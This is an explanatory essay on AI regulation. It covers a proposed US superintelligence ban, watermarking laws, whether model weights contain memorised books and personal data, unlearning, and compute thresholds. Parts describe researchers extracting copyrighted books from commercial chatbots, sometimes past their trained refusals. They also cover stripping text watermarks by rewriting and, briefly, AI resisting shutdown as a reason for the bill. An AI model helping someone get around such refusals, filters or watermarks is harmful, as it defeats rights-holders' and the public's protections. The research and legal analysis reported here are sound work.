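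The change from "match" to "beat" matters. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals people at most intellectual work. By that description, the early wording might have outlawed Astra on the day it came out. The later wording is less restrictive, but a court would still have to decide whether "human" performance means an average adult's or an expert's, and how to count domains.

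The bill's list of warning signs causes more trouble. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill gives six examples and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

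Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. It cites the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

The charge depends largely on the meaning of "automate". If automating part of the research is enough, the bill covers existing models and much older software, since engineers have long used programs that test training settings automatically. If a system must automate the whole process, from choosing a question to training the next model, probably no public model qualifies. Defence lawyers and prosecutors would both quote a press release, but it can't settle which reading is correct.

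"Greatly accelerate" is easier to satisfy. Reason cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. A jury could well consider that great acceleration. Based on the text it quotes, Reason has a strong case that some existing models are covered. The penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations and go up to 20 years in prison.

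This doesn't show that the sponsors misunderstand AI. Their press release describes current models as highly capable, a more up-to-date view than many of their colleagues hold. They also intend to stop work at the frontier. The bill would immediately pause development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives the purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

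Their best argument is that a ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed would have to be enforced against something that might be able to resist. Anyone who accepts the danger therefore has to act on earlier signs, which will appear in systems that are not yet superintelligent. Some people in the industry agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

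This justifies a list of warning signs, but not an outright ban on every system that shows one. The ban also fits badly with the bill's plan to let companies apply, after the pause, for charters to build advanced AI. The most advanced models are the ones most likely to show a listed trait, so if the trait alone makes them illegal, there may be little left to charter. The sponsors' early summary offers a possible solution, in which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That might work for a tendency to resist shutdown. But the ability to do AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and reading papers, so a developer could hardly remove it without ruining the model for ordinary customers.

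The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that the current bill uses the term once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would need a definition that distinguishes an AI that helps an engineer fix a training program from one that runs the research by itself.

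### Watermarks and "technically feasible"

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. California's SB 942 requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Both laws assume that a mark can stay attached to the content.

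Watermarking is easier with pictures than with text. A photograph has millions of pixels, and a program can adjust many of them slightly without a visible change. Words can't be adjusted slightly in this way, so the usual method for text influences which words are chosen. Before the program picks each token, it uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes green tokens a little more probable. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

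In 200 tokens of human writing, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If the watermark raises the count to 140, the text is more than five standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 million human passages. If someone then rewrites the text and the count falls to 120, the result is much weaker evidence, because roughly 3 in 1,000 human passages score that high by chance. A university that treated a score of 120 as proof would falsely accuse about 30 students for every 10,000 honest essays.

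A heavier rewrite removes the watermark altogether. Because the program that picks the tokens adds the watermark, anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave that step out. A law that literally required AI text to stay detectable permanently would therefore be impossible to comply with.

The drafters knew that the technology was limited. California left text out of the duty and requires permanence only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The EU requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of costs, the type of content and the state of the art. This is a sensible way to write law when the technology is uncertain, because the duty grows stricter as methods improve, without legislators having to vote again or write one year's watermarking method into a statute.

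The phrase also leaves a regulator or court to decide what was feasible, on what date and for what size of company. Much of the evidence will come from providers who would save money if little were found to be feasible. In the EU text, the phrase qualifies how good the marking must be, but not the basic duty to mark the output and make it detectable. A provider of text systems could therefore do everything feasible and still be unsure whether it had complied.

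### Four kinds of error

An overly broad bill usually gets noticed quickly, because the companies it would affect employ people to read legislation. Reason published its objection within two months of the superintelligence bill's introduction. Such complaints are often self-interested and sometimes correct, and legislators can usually address them by narrowing a definition before the vote.

A law that covers too little gets much less attention than one that covers too much, because companies don't complain to the legislature that their products are exempt. The gap in the EU's research exclusion became urgent only after agents had broken into other people's systems. A city could leave licence plate readers off its AI register for years without anyone objecting.

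When a law demands the impossible, companies may ignore it, withdraw the product, or make a token effort and hope the regulator accepts it. The regulator can then choose whom to punish, since every company that still offers the product is in breach. An unqualified duty to make watermarks permanent would have this effect, and so might an order to remove research ability from a general-purpose model. Some people say that duties to delete personal data from a trained model are also impossible to meet. Whether they are right depends on what the model's weights contain.

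False assurance is harder to detect because everyone may be obeying the law. An employer can use a hiring model unfairly even though it has a valid audit, and a newspaper can find no watermark in a photograph and wrongly conclude that the photograph is real. Legislators can also create false assurance while correcting another error. Adding "as far as technically feasible" to a watermarking duty makes it possible to comply, but some AI-generated content will then lawfully carry no detectable mark. People who have heard only that AI output must be labelled will tend to trust that content.

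## Does a trained model contain the texts and personal data it learned from?

Whether a company can obey an order to delete someone's data from a trained model, and how copyright law applies to that model, both depend on what the weights contain. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, the company copied the novel by training the model, and anyone who downloads the weights copies it again, even if nobody ever asks the model for a line of it. American courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that courts could also order the destruction of an infringing model. If the weights contain no copy, the novelist can still sue over the files used in training or over what the chatbot writes, but has little claim against the model itself.

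Plaintiffs in these lawsuits call language models giant copy machines, while defendants say the weights hold only "statistical correlations". Both descriptions are simple, and researchers can now measure how accurate each one is for a given book.

### How researchers find memorised text

A model has memorised particular training data when its weights encode that data, and extraction is getting the model to output it. Nobody can yet read a passage directly from the weights, so researchers infer memorisation from extraction. They give the model the start of a passage and see whether it continues with the exact words of the original.

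The inference works only for long passages, because any competent model will sometimes produce a common phrase by chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (A. Feder Cooper, 2026) gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls very quickly with length. If the model gives the correct tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.97, it will write a 50-token passage verbatim in 0.97^50, or about 22 per cent, of tries. At an average of 0.9, the figure is about 0.5 per cent, and at 0.8 it is about 1 in 70,000. Most sentences in a novel could continue in many ways, so a model that has learned only good English will have a far lower chance than that of reproducing a passage it has never seen.

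Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this test to 14 models whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks. They chose half the books at random and half by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with the exact next 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which comes to roughly 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

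To check whether coincidence could explain the results, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models they were testing. Apart from a copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in one such novel, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, reached a probability of 10^-13 per cent. A threshold of 0.1 per cent is therefore very cautious, and the results probably understate how much the models had memorised.

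Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised more than the others, and even it could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen Books3 passages. But it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table shows how much of each book lies in passages that the model reproduces verbatim with at least the stated probability, as measured by Cooper and colleagues. Books3 was in the training data of all three models.

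| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was the lead plaintiff in a suit against Meta. On these figures, he would have had a weak case that Llama contains his book, while J. K. Rowling would have a strong one. This variation is a problem for class actions, which need class members to have similar claims. It is equally a problem for a defendant who cites the 0.6 per cent average as proof that memorisation is a rare bug.

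The team also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a law review article by two members of the team, reports that the result matched the original at 99.2 per cent. This was possible even though less than half the book reaches a probability of 50 per cent in the table, because the researchers used a program that searches for the most probable continuation instead of picking tokens at random. A continuation with a probability of 1 per cent can still be more probable than any other. The model also used American spelling while the Books3 file used British spelling, so an exact-match test would have missed some passages that the model had plainly memorised.

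The law review article wrongly says that the extraction probabilities for such books are over 95 per cent "in all locations", which the team's own table contradicts. A judge who relied on that sentence would think that Llama reproduces any page of *Harry Potter* almost every time someone prompts it with the preceding words.

### Commercial models and a disputed number

Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and add filters to the product. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models. They recovered about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. With Gemini and Grok, they didn't have to defeat the model's trained refusals.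 All four models are old now, and the settings differed between them, so the figures don't rank the companies. But the results show that a product can withhold a book that its model has memorised. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure may reflect that refusal more than how much of the book its weights contain.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reports that three commercial models, after further training on novels, could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a copyrighted book that was not among those novels. Cooper published a critique in September 2026, explaining that plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had been asking about the paper because they wanted to cite it.

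Cooper objects to the way the paper counts. For each excerpt, the models wrote 100 versions from a detailed plot summary. A word in the book counted as "covered" if it fell within any run of five words that also appeared in any version. Five words is far fewer than 37, and Cooper's example, "two cups on the table", could come from almost any novel. The summaries gave the models the names, the events and their order, so a model could match a short phrase by rearranging what it had just read. The paper's method removes runs of five words that also appear in the prompt, but that doesn't catch rearrangement. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

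In the paper's own control, models with further training on synthetic stories scored lower than models with further training on real novels, which suggests that the task alone doesn't produce the high scores. But GPT-4o still scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that control, and the paper described such results as near zero. A better control would use books published after the models were trained. Without one, nobody can say how much of the 85–90 per cent is coincidence, and if a plaintiff cited the figure in court, the other side's expert could easily challenge it. Cooper accepts the longest unbroken matches, of up to about 460 words, as real extraction, so those are safer to cite for the passages they cover.

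### When does a model "contain" a passage?

Better measurement won't settle this entirely. Suppose a model gives the tokens of a passage an average probability of 0.8, so that it would write the whole passage once in about 70,000 tries. No ordinary user will see the passage, and the Books3 experiment wouldn't have counted it. But it is more than ten billion times as probable as any passage in the control novel, excluding the copyright notice and the quotations. Unless the passage is unusually predictable, training has almost certainly left a trace of it in the weights. A computer scientist could reasonably say that the model contains the passage, and a judge could just as reasonably say that the law should disregard a copy nobody can get at.

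To judge whether a model contains a text, it makes sense to ask how much of the text a person has to put in to get the rest out. Lemley and Cooper compare models to Microsoft Word, which can produce all seven Harry Potter novels but doesn't contain them, because the user has to type them in. Llama 3.1 70B needs only a few words to produce the other 300 pages.

The answer depends on the program that picks the tokens as well as on the weights. If the program picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, a passage with a probability of 0.1 per cent takes about a thousand tries on average. If it searches for the most probable continuation, it will often produce much the same passage on the first try. An expert who tells a court that a model reproduces a poem "once in a thousand tries" should also say which method of picking tokens the figure is based on.

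Comparisons with familiar file types have misled people on both sides. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generator company Stability AI, boasted that it had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a file of two to four gigabytes, and artists suing the company quoted him in their complaint. Training is compression in a technical sense, since a model that predicts text well can also be used to encode it in fewer bits. But unlike a ZIP file, from which everything can be recovered, a language model can't reproduce most of its training data at all. The writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web is more accurate, as long as one adds, as Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann did, that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp.

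A guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, makes the opposite mistake. It cites an estimate that models store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a billion weights could then hold about 450 megabytes, far less than its training data, so it couldn't have memorised everything. But the text of *The Great Gatsby* takes up about 0.27 megabytes, so the model would have room for more than 1,600 books of that length. Its total capacity doesn't show whether it contains any given book. Lemley and Cooper add that the estimate comes from small models trained under very particular conditions.

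### Munich and London

The first two European courts to rule on this question did so a week apart, and their answers seem to conflict. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court held that the fixation of the lyrics in the model was itself a reproduction under copyright law, and that ChatGPT's output of them in response to simple prompts was another, according to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025).

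The court reasoned much as the researchers do. The lyrics were in the training data, ChatGPT's output matched them, and they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court left open how memorisation works inside the network, and it didn't matter to the judges that the weights hold the lyrics as probabilities rather than readable text. This was a sensible use of technical evidence, because the court insisted on the fact it needed, that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics, and didn't wait for an explanation of the mechanism that nobody could have supplied.

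The ruling is less helpful when content is harder to extract from a model. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, the ruling's theory treats a model as a reproduction if it can regenerate protected content "upon request". This is easy to apply if one request is enough, but it is much less clear what a court should do if regenerating the content takes 70,000 requests or further training.

The stage of training at which the copying happens also matters. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the ruling, distinguishes at least five stages. In the first, a company collects texts and turns them into tokens, making ordinary copies on its disks. EU law's exception for text and data mining lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically, unless the owner has reserved the right. The Munich court held that the exception doesn't cover lyrics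 that stay in the model, since keeping a song isn't part of analysing it. A company could therefore be liable for lyrics that stay in its model even if it was allowed to copy them when it collected the texts. The ruling is under appeal.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 4 November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, but it didn't argue that the weights stored copies. The court held that something that has never contained a copy of a work can't be an infringing copy of it, and cited evidence that the weights "do not directly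 store the pixel values" of the training images.

The two courts reached conflicting conclusions partly because of what the claimants chose to plead. They also considered different models, media and evidence. An author who proved to an English court that a language model reproduces her book could fairly argue that the Getty ruling doesn't apply to her. Getty has since obtained permission to appeal.

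In 2026 the Munich court extended its reasoning to music. Conventus Law reports that in *GEMA v Suno* the court barred the American company Suno from four acts involving six compositions, including reproduction through memorisation in the model in Germany. It also applied American law to the training in the United States and rejected the defence of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. The same chamber decided both GEMA cases, so the second ruling doesn't independently confirm the first. But it does show why it matters legally whether a model's weights contain a song. If they do, a company that trains its model abroad may still make a copy in Germany by running the model there.

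### The Advocate General's opinion

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*, may not settle this question. A Hungarian web publisher claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini reproduced them in its answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who gives the Court independent advice, recommended that it decline to answer the two questions about training. He found no evidence that the articles had been in the training data, and he doesn't think training is an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers.

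Advocate General Szpunar discusses training in case the Court wants his view, but he labels that part of his opinion hypothetical and warns that some of his views in it are provisional. The contents page of Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, lists "the trained model in itself" as a separate topic under a heading which states that using works for training involves reproducing them. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the text and data mining exception generally permits training. The release doesn't mention whether the finished model is a copy.

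Szpunar proposes a test for the chatbot's answers that hardly depends on the model's weights. One factor is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. The other is whether the answer only reports the facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider would be liable if such reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it.

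A court applying such a test must distinguish retrieval from memorisation. If Gemini retrieves an article and repeats three paragraphs of it, the match is too long to be a coincidence, but it is no evidence that the article is in the weights. An expert could check by running the same request with retrieval switched off.

After the hearing, Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex wrote in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026) that one line of Szpunar's questions was "particularly problematic". His title refers to the usual practice of treating a model's inputs and outputs as separate legal questions. Separating them is sensible, but memorisation connects them, because a model's outputs are the main evidence of what it retained from training. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that individual users, not platform providers,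 are responsible for those outputs. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* urges the Court to characterise this fast-moving technology carefully. The Society fears that a rash decision would push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals.

The Court doesn't have to follow Szpunar's opinion, though it usually follows its Advocates General. According to AFP's *IA* (2026), a judgment should come within about six months of the opinion.

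### A functional test

No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. The US Copyright Office said in 2025 that it can be. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The Act's drafters in 1976 weren't thinking of an object that reproduces a work only some of the time.

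Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. A model that contains a copy might still be lawful as fair use.

The middle cases are harder, such as a model that needs a thousand tries to produce a page. Lemley and Cooper doubt that one can call that page a copy in the model without saying the same of the 999 other outputs. This seems too generous to the defendant. The other outputs are mostly new sentences, and each may be less probable than the memorised page. Unlike them, an output that exactly matches a real book over 50 tokens needs an explanation. But Lemley and Cooper's prediction about the courts may well be right, because judges will be reluctant to condemn a model over text that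 nobody can obtain in practice.

A functional test would spare the courts most of the argument about files and compression. It would also make a model's legal status depend on the extraction methods available at the time. New methods keep finding memorised text that older ones missed, so a lawful model could become an infringing copy without any change to its weights. The courts would also have to decide for whom extraction must be straightforward, since a customer using a chat window faces refusals and filters that an engineer with the downloaded weights can ignore. Cooper and Lemley, who has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in such cases, themselves call the likely result unsatisfying as policy.

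### Personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see, correct and in some circumstances erase the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If a model's weights contain personal data, these rights may apply to the weights.

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and leaves only mathematical relations between them, with no reference to an individual. On this view, people could exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

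Training a model on tokens doesn't show that it stores no personal data. Llama was also trained on *Harry Potter* as tokens, and it reproduced the text almost completely. An ordinary computer file stores a name as numbers too, but that doesn't make the file anonymous. The Hamburg authority had a better argument, that extracting personal data from a model usually takes disproportionate effort. But that depends on the model and the extraction method, so it can't show that no model stores personal data.

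The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that authorities can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant for both extracting the personal data of people in the training set and obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This resembles Lemley and Cooper's functional test but is stricter for developers, who must document why the risk is insignificant.

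The Board's approach fits the evidence better than Hamburg's, although testing for personal data is harder than testing for books. A phone number or a date of birth is much shorter than 50 tokens, but length is only a proxy for how improbable a chance match would be. A random guess at a ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of being right, so one correct phone number can be strong evidence of memorisation if the prompt didn't supply it. A guess at a birthday without the year has a one in 365 chance, so to learn anything from birthdays, testers would have to ask about many people in the training data and compare the results with those for similar people who weren't in it.

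In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. If the model generated the date afresh each time, as with the invented court cases, the weights may have held no false entry to correct. ChatGPT was still making a false statement about the person, and a duty that applied to outputs would have covered it.

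### What "unlearning" can deliver

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The most thorough method is to delete the data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a large model for every deletion request is far too expensive, but a company can collect requests and leave the data out of its next model.

Even retraining a model without a document may not remove the information a person wants erased. Suppose a woman asks a company to erase a newspaper article about her bankruptcy. If 30 other pages in the training set mention the bankruptcy, the retrained model may still report it, even though the article no longer has any influence on the model. A legislature that writes a duty to erase "data" from models should decide whether "data" means a particular document or everything the model can say about a person.

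Methods that need less computation adjust the existing model's weights until it stops producing the unwanted text, but they often hide the text without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to keep a model useful for other purposes. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers rounded the weights to save memory, a routine step known as quantisation, the figure rose to 83 per cent. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of the change. Further training can also bring out memorised text that a chatbot doesn't normally produce, as Cooper notes even while criticising *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

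A company's compliance with a duty to erase data from a model is hard to prove. Extracting the data shows that the model still contains it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt. An honest developer can therefore report that the model passed certain tests on a certain date, but not that the data has been erased.

A filter on the output stops the product from displaying the data but doesn't change the weights. That may be most of what someone needs if she mainly wants to keep strangers from getting her address from a chatbot, and it can work within a day. But the company has to keep her name on a list to block it, so it still holds some of her personal data. The filter also doesn't affect weights that other people have downloaded, and an order to the developer can't recall those copies.

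The Board's opinion lets authorities choose a remedy that fits the case, including ordering a company to delete an unlawfully trained model. If millions of people use a model, deleting it over one person's address would be hard to justify as proportionate. Deletion would be easier to justify if the developer had knowingly trained the model on a stolen medical database and could not show that the records were impossible to recover.

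Developers can do more about memorisation before training than after it. Models are more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in the training data, so removing duplicates reduces the risk. If a developer deletes a phone number from every page of the training data, it can't end up in the weights. A regulator can also search a training set for a phone number directly, which nobody can yet do with the weights.

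## Can training compute tell the law which models are dangerous?

A model's training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train it, which engineers often measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone with the developer's records can estimate this number, even though nobody can yet read off what the model's weights contain. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training compute to identify the models that need the most attention.

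The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, as the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows.

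The two states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act also had a spending test: it applied to developers whose compute costs exceeded $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue.

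### Why count operations?

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), gives several reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects rich companies.

Training compute can be estimated earlier than most other evidence is available, because a company has to reserve thousands of chips before it can train a model, and nobody can test the model until it exists. The Act relies on this planning. Under recital 112, as reproduced by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, providers should give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers will usually know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins.

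California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It conceded in the same findings, reproduced by AGORA, that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need another law. New York's law also doesn't cover firms that only use or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

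Across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues discuss, those with more training compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. But legislators worry about particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and the same researchers warn that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks.

### Working out the number

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

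training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameter count is the number of weights in the model. To process a token, the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so the total is about six operations per weight for each token.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU line. With 405 billion parameters and the same data, the result is about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the EU line at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if trained on 24 trillion tokens. The larger one would need about 41 trillion to reach the American line.

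Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of the larger size. Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations using the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 using a more detailed calculation.

An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of at most about 10^15 operations a second. Training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of that maximum. At 40 per cent, the run would take about 67 days. If a company had kept that many chips busy for two months and declared only 5 × 10^24 operations, the inspector would have good reason to ask how the chips had been used.

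In 23 cases where Erben and colleagues could compare the two methods, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One method might therefore put a model at 8 × 10^24 and the other at 1.1 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the EU line. They resolve this by taking the geometric mean, which here is about 9.4 × 10^24, so the model would avoid the presumption. Even with this rule, a company near the line will have a strong interest in how the regulator counts.

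What to count is also open to argument. Recital 111 of the Act, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but would leave that compute out, because a developer can reuse the same text for many models. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, only the 40 billion go into the formula, and its compute is a tenth of what its size suggests.

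### What loosens the link between compute and ability

Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the compute required for a given ability halves every year. Two years later, a developer can use 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the threshold, to train a model that would have needed 10^25 when the threshold was set.

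The actual rate is hard to measure, because repeating experiments at the largest scale is very expensive. Prices provide indirect evidence. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. These are prices for running models, and they fall partly because chips get cheaper and sellers compete. A regulator can't use them to work out how fast to lower a limit on training compute, but they suggest that a given level of ability won't stay expensive for long.

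Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. A model for such a card might have 30 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the EU threshold. Small models may do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar work, so these measures may understate the gap. Even so, a compute threshold that covers this year's most dangerous model could miss a model with similar abilities next year.

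Distillation speeds this up. A developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, and the small model gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating most of the original training. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which further training on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of the original compute. They add that small models seem less flexible than large ones across different fields.

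Legislators can also count the compute of the stronger model from which a model was distilled. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission's 2025 guidelines do this when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. This is practical when one company owns both models, but a developer who distils a competitor's chatbot may not know how much compute went into it. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, but the current definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such clause.

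Later training by reinforcement, in which a program rewards a model for correct solutions, also raises ability by more than its share of the compute would suggest. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1 per cent to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 reasoning model in later training, and Erben and colleagues judge the improvement disproportionately large. All three laws count these operations. But if a model took 7 × 10^24 operations to pretrain and the developer used a fifth of the total compute for reinforcement, the total would be 8.75 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold, even though the model might reason far better than before.

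None of the laws counts the computation a model does when it is used. A model can often solve harder problems by writing out pages of reasoning before it answers. The model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token of output. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, it does a hundred times as many operations, while its training compute stays at 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A customer who pays for long reasoning may therefore get abilities from the model that don't appear under the developer's standard settings.

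### How many models cross the line?

Growing training budgets put more models over a fixed threshold, even though better methods let some capable models stay under it. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that in April 2025 about 30 public models were above 10^25 operations and two were above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above the American 10^26 threshold. Such forecasts are fragile. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007.

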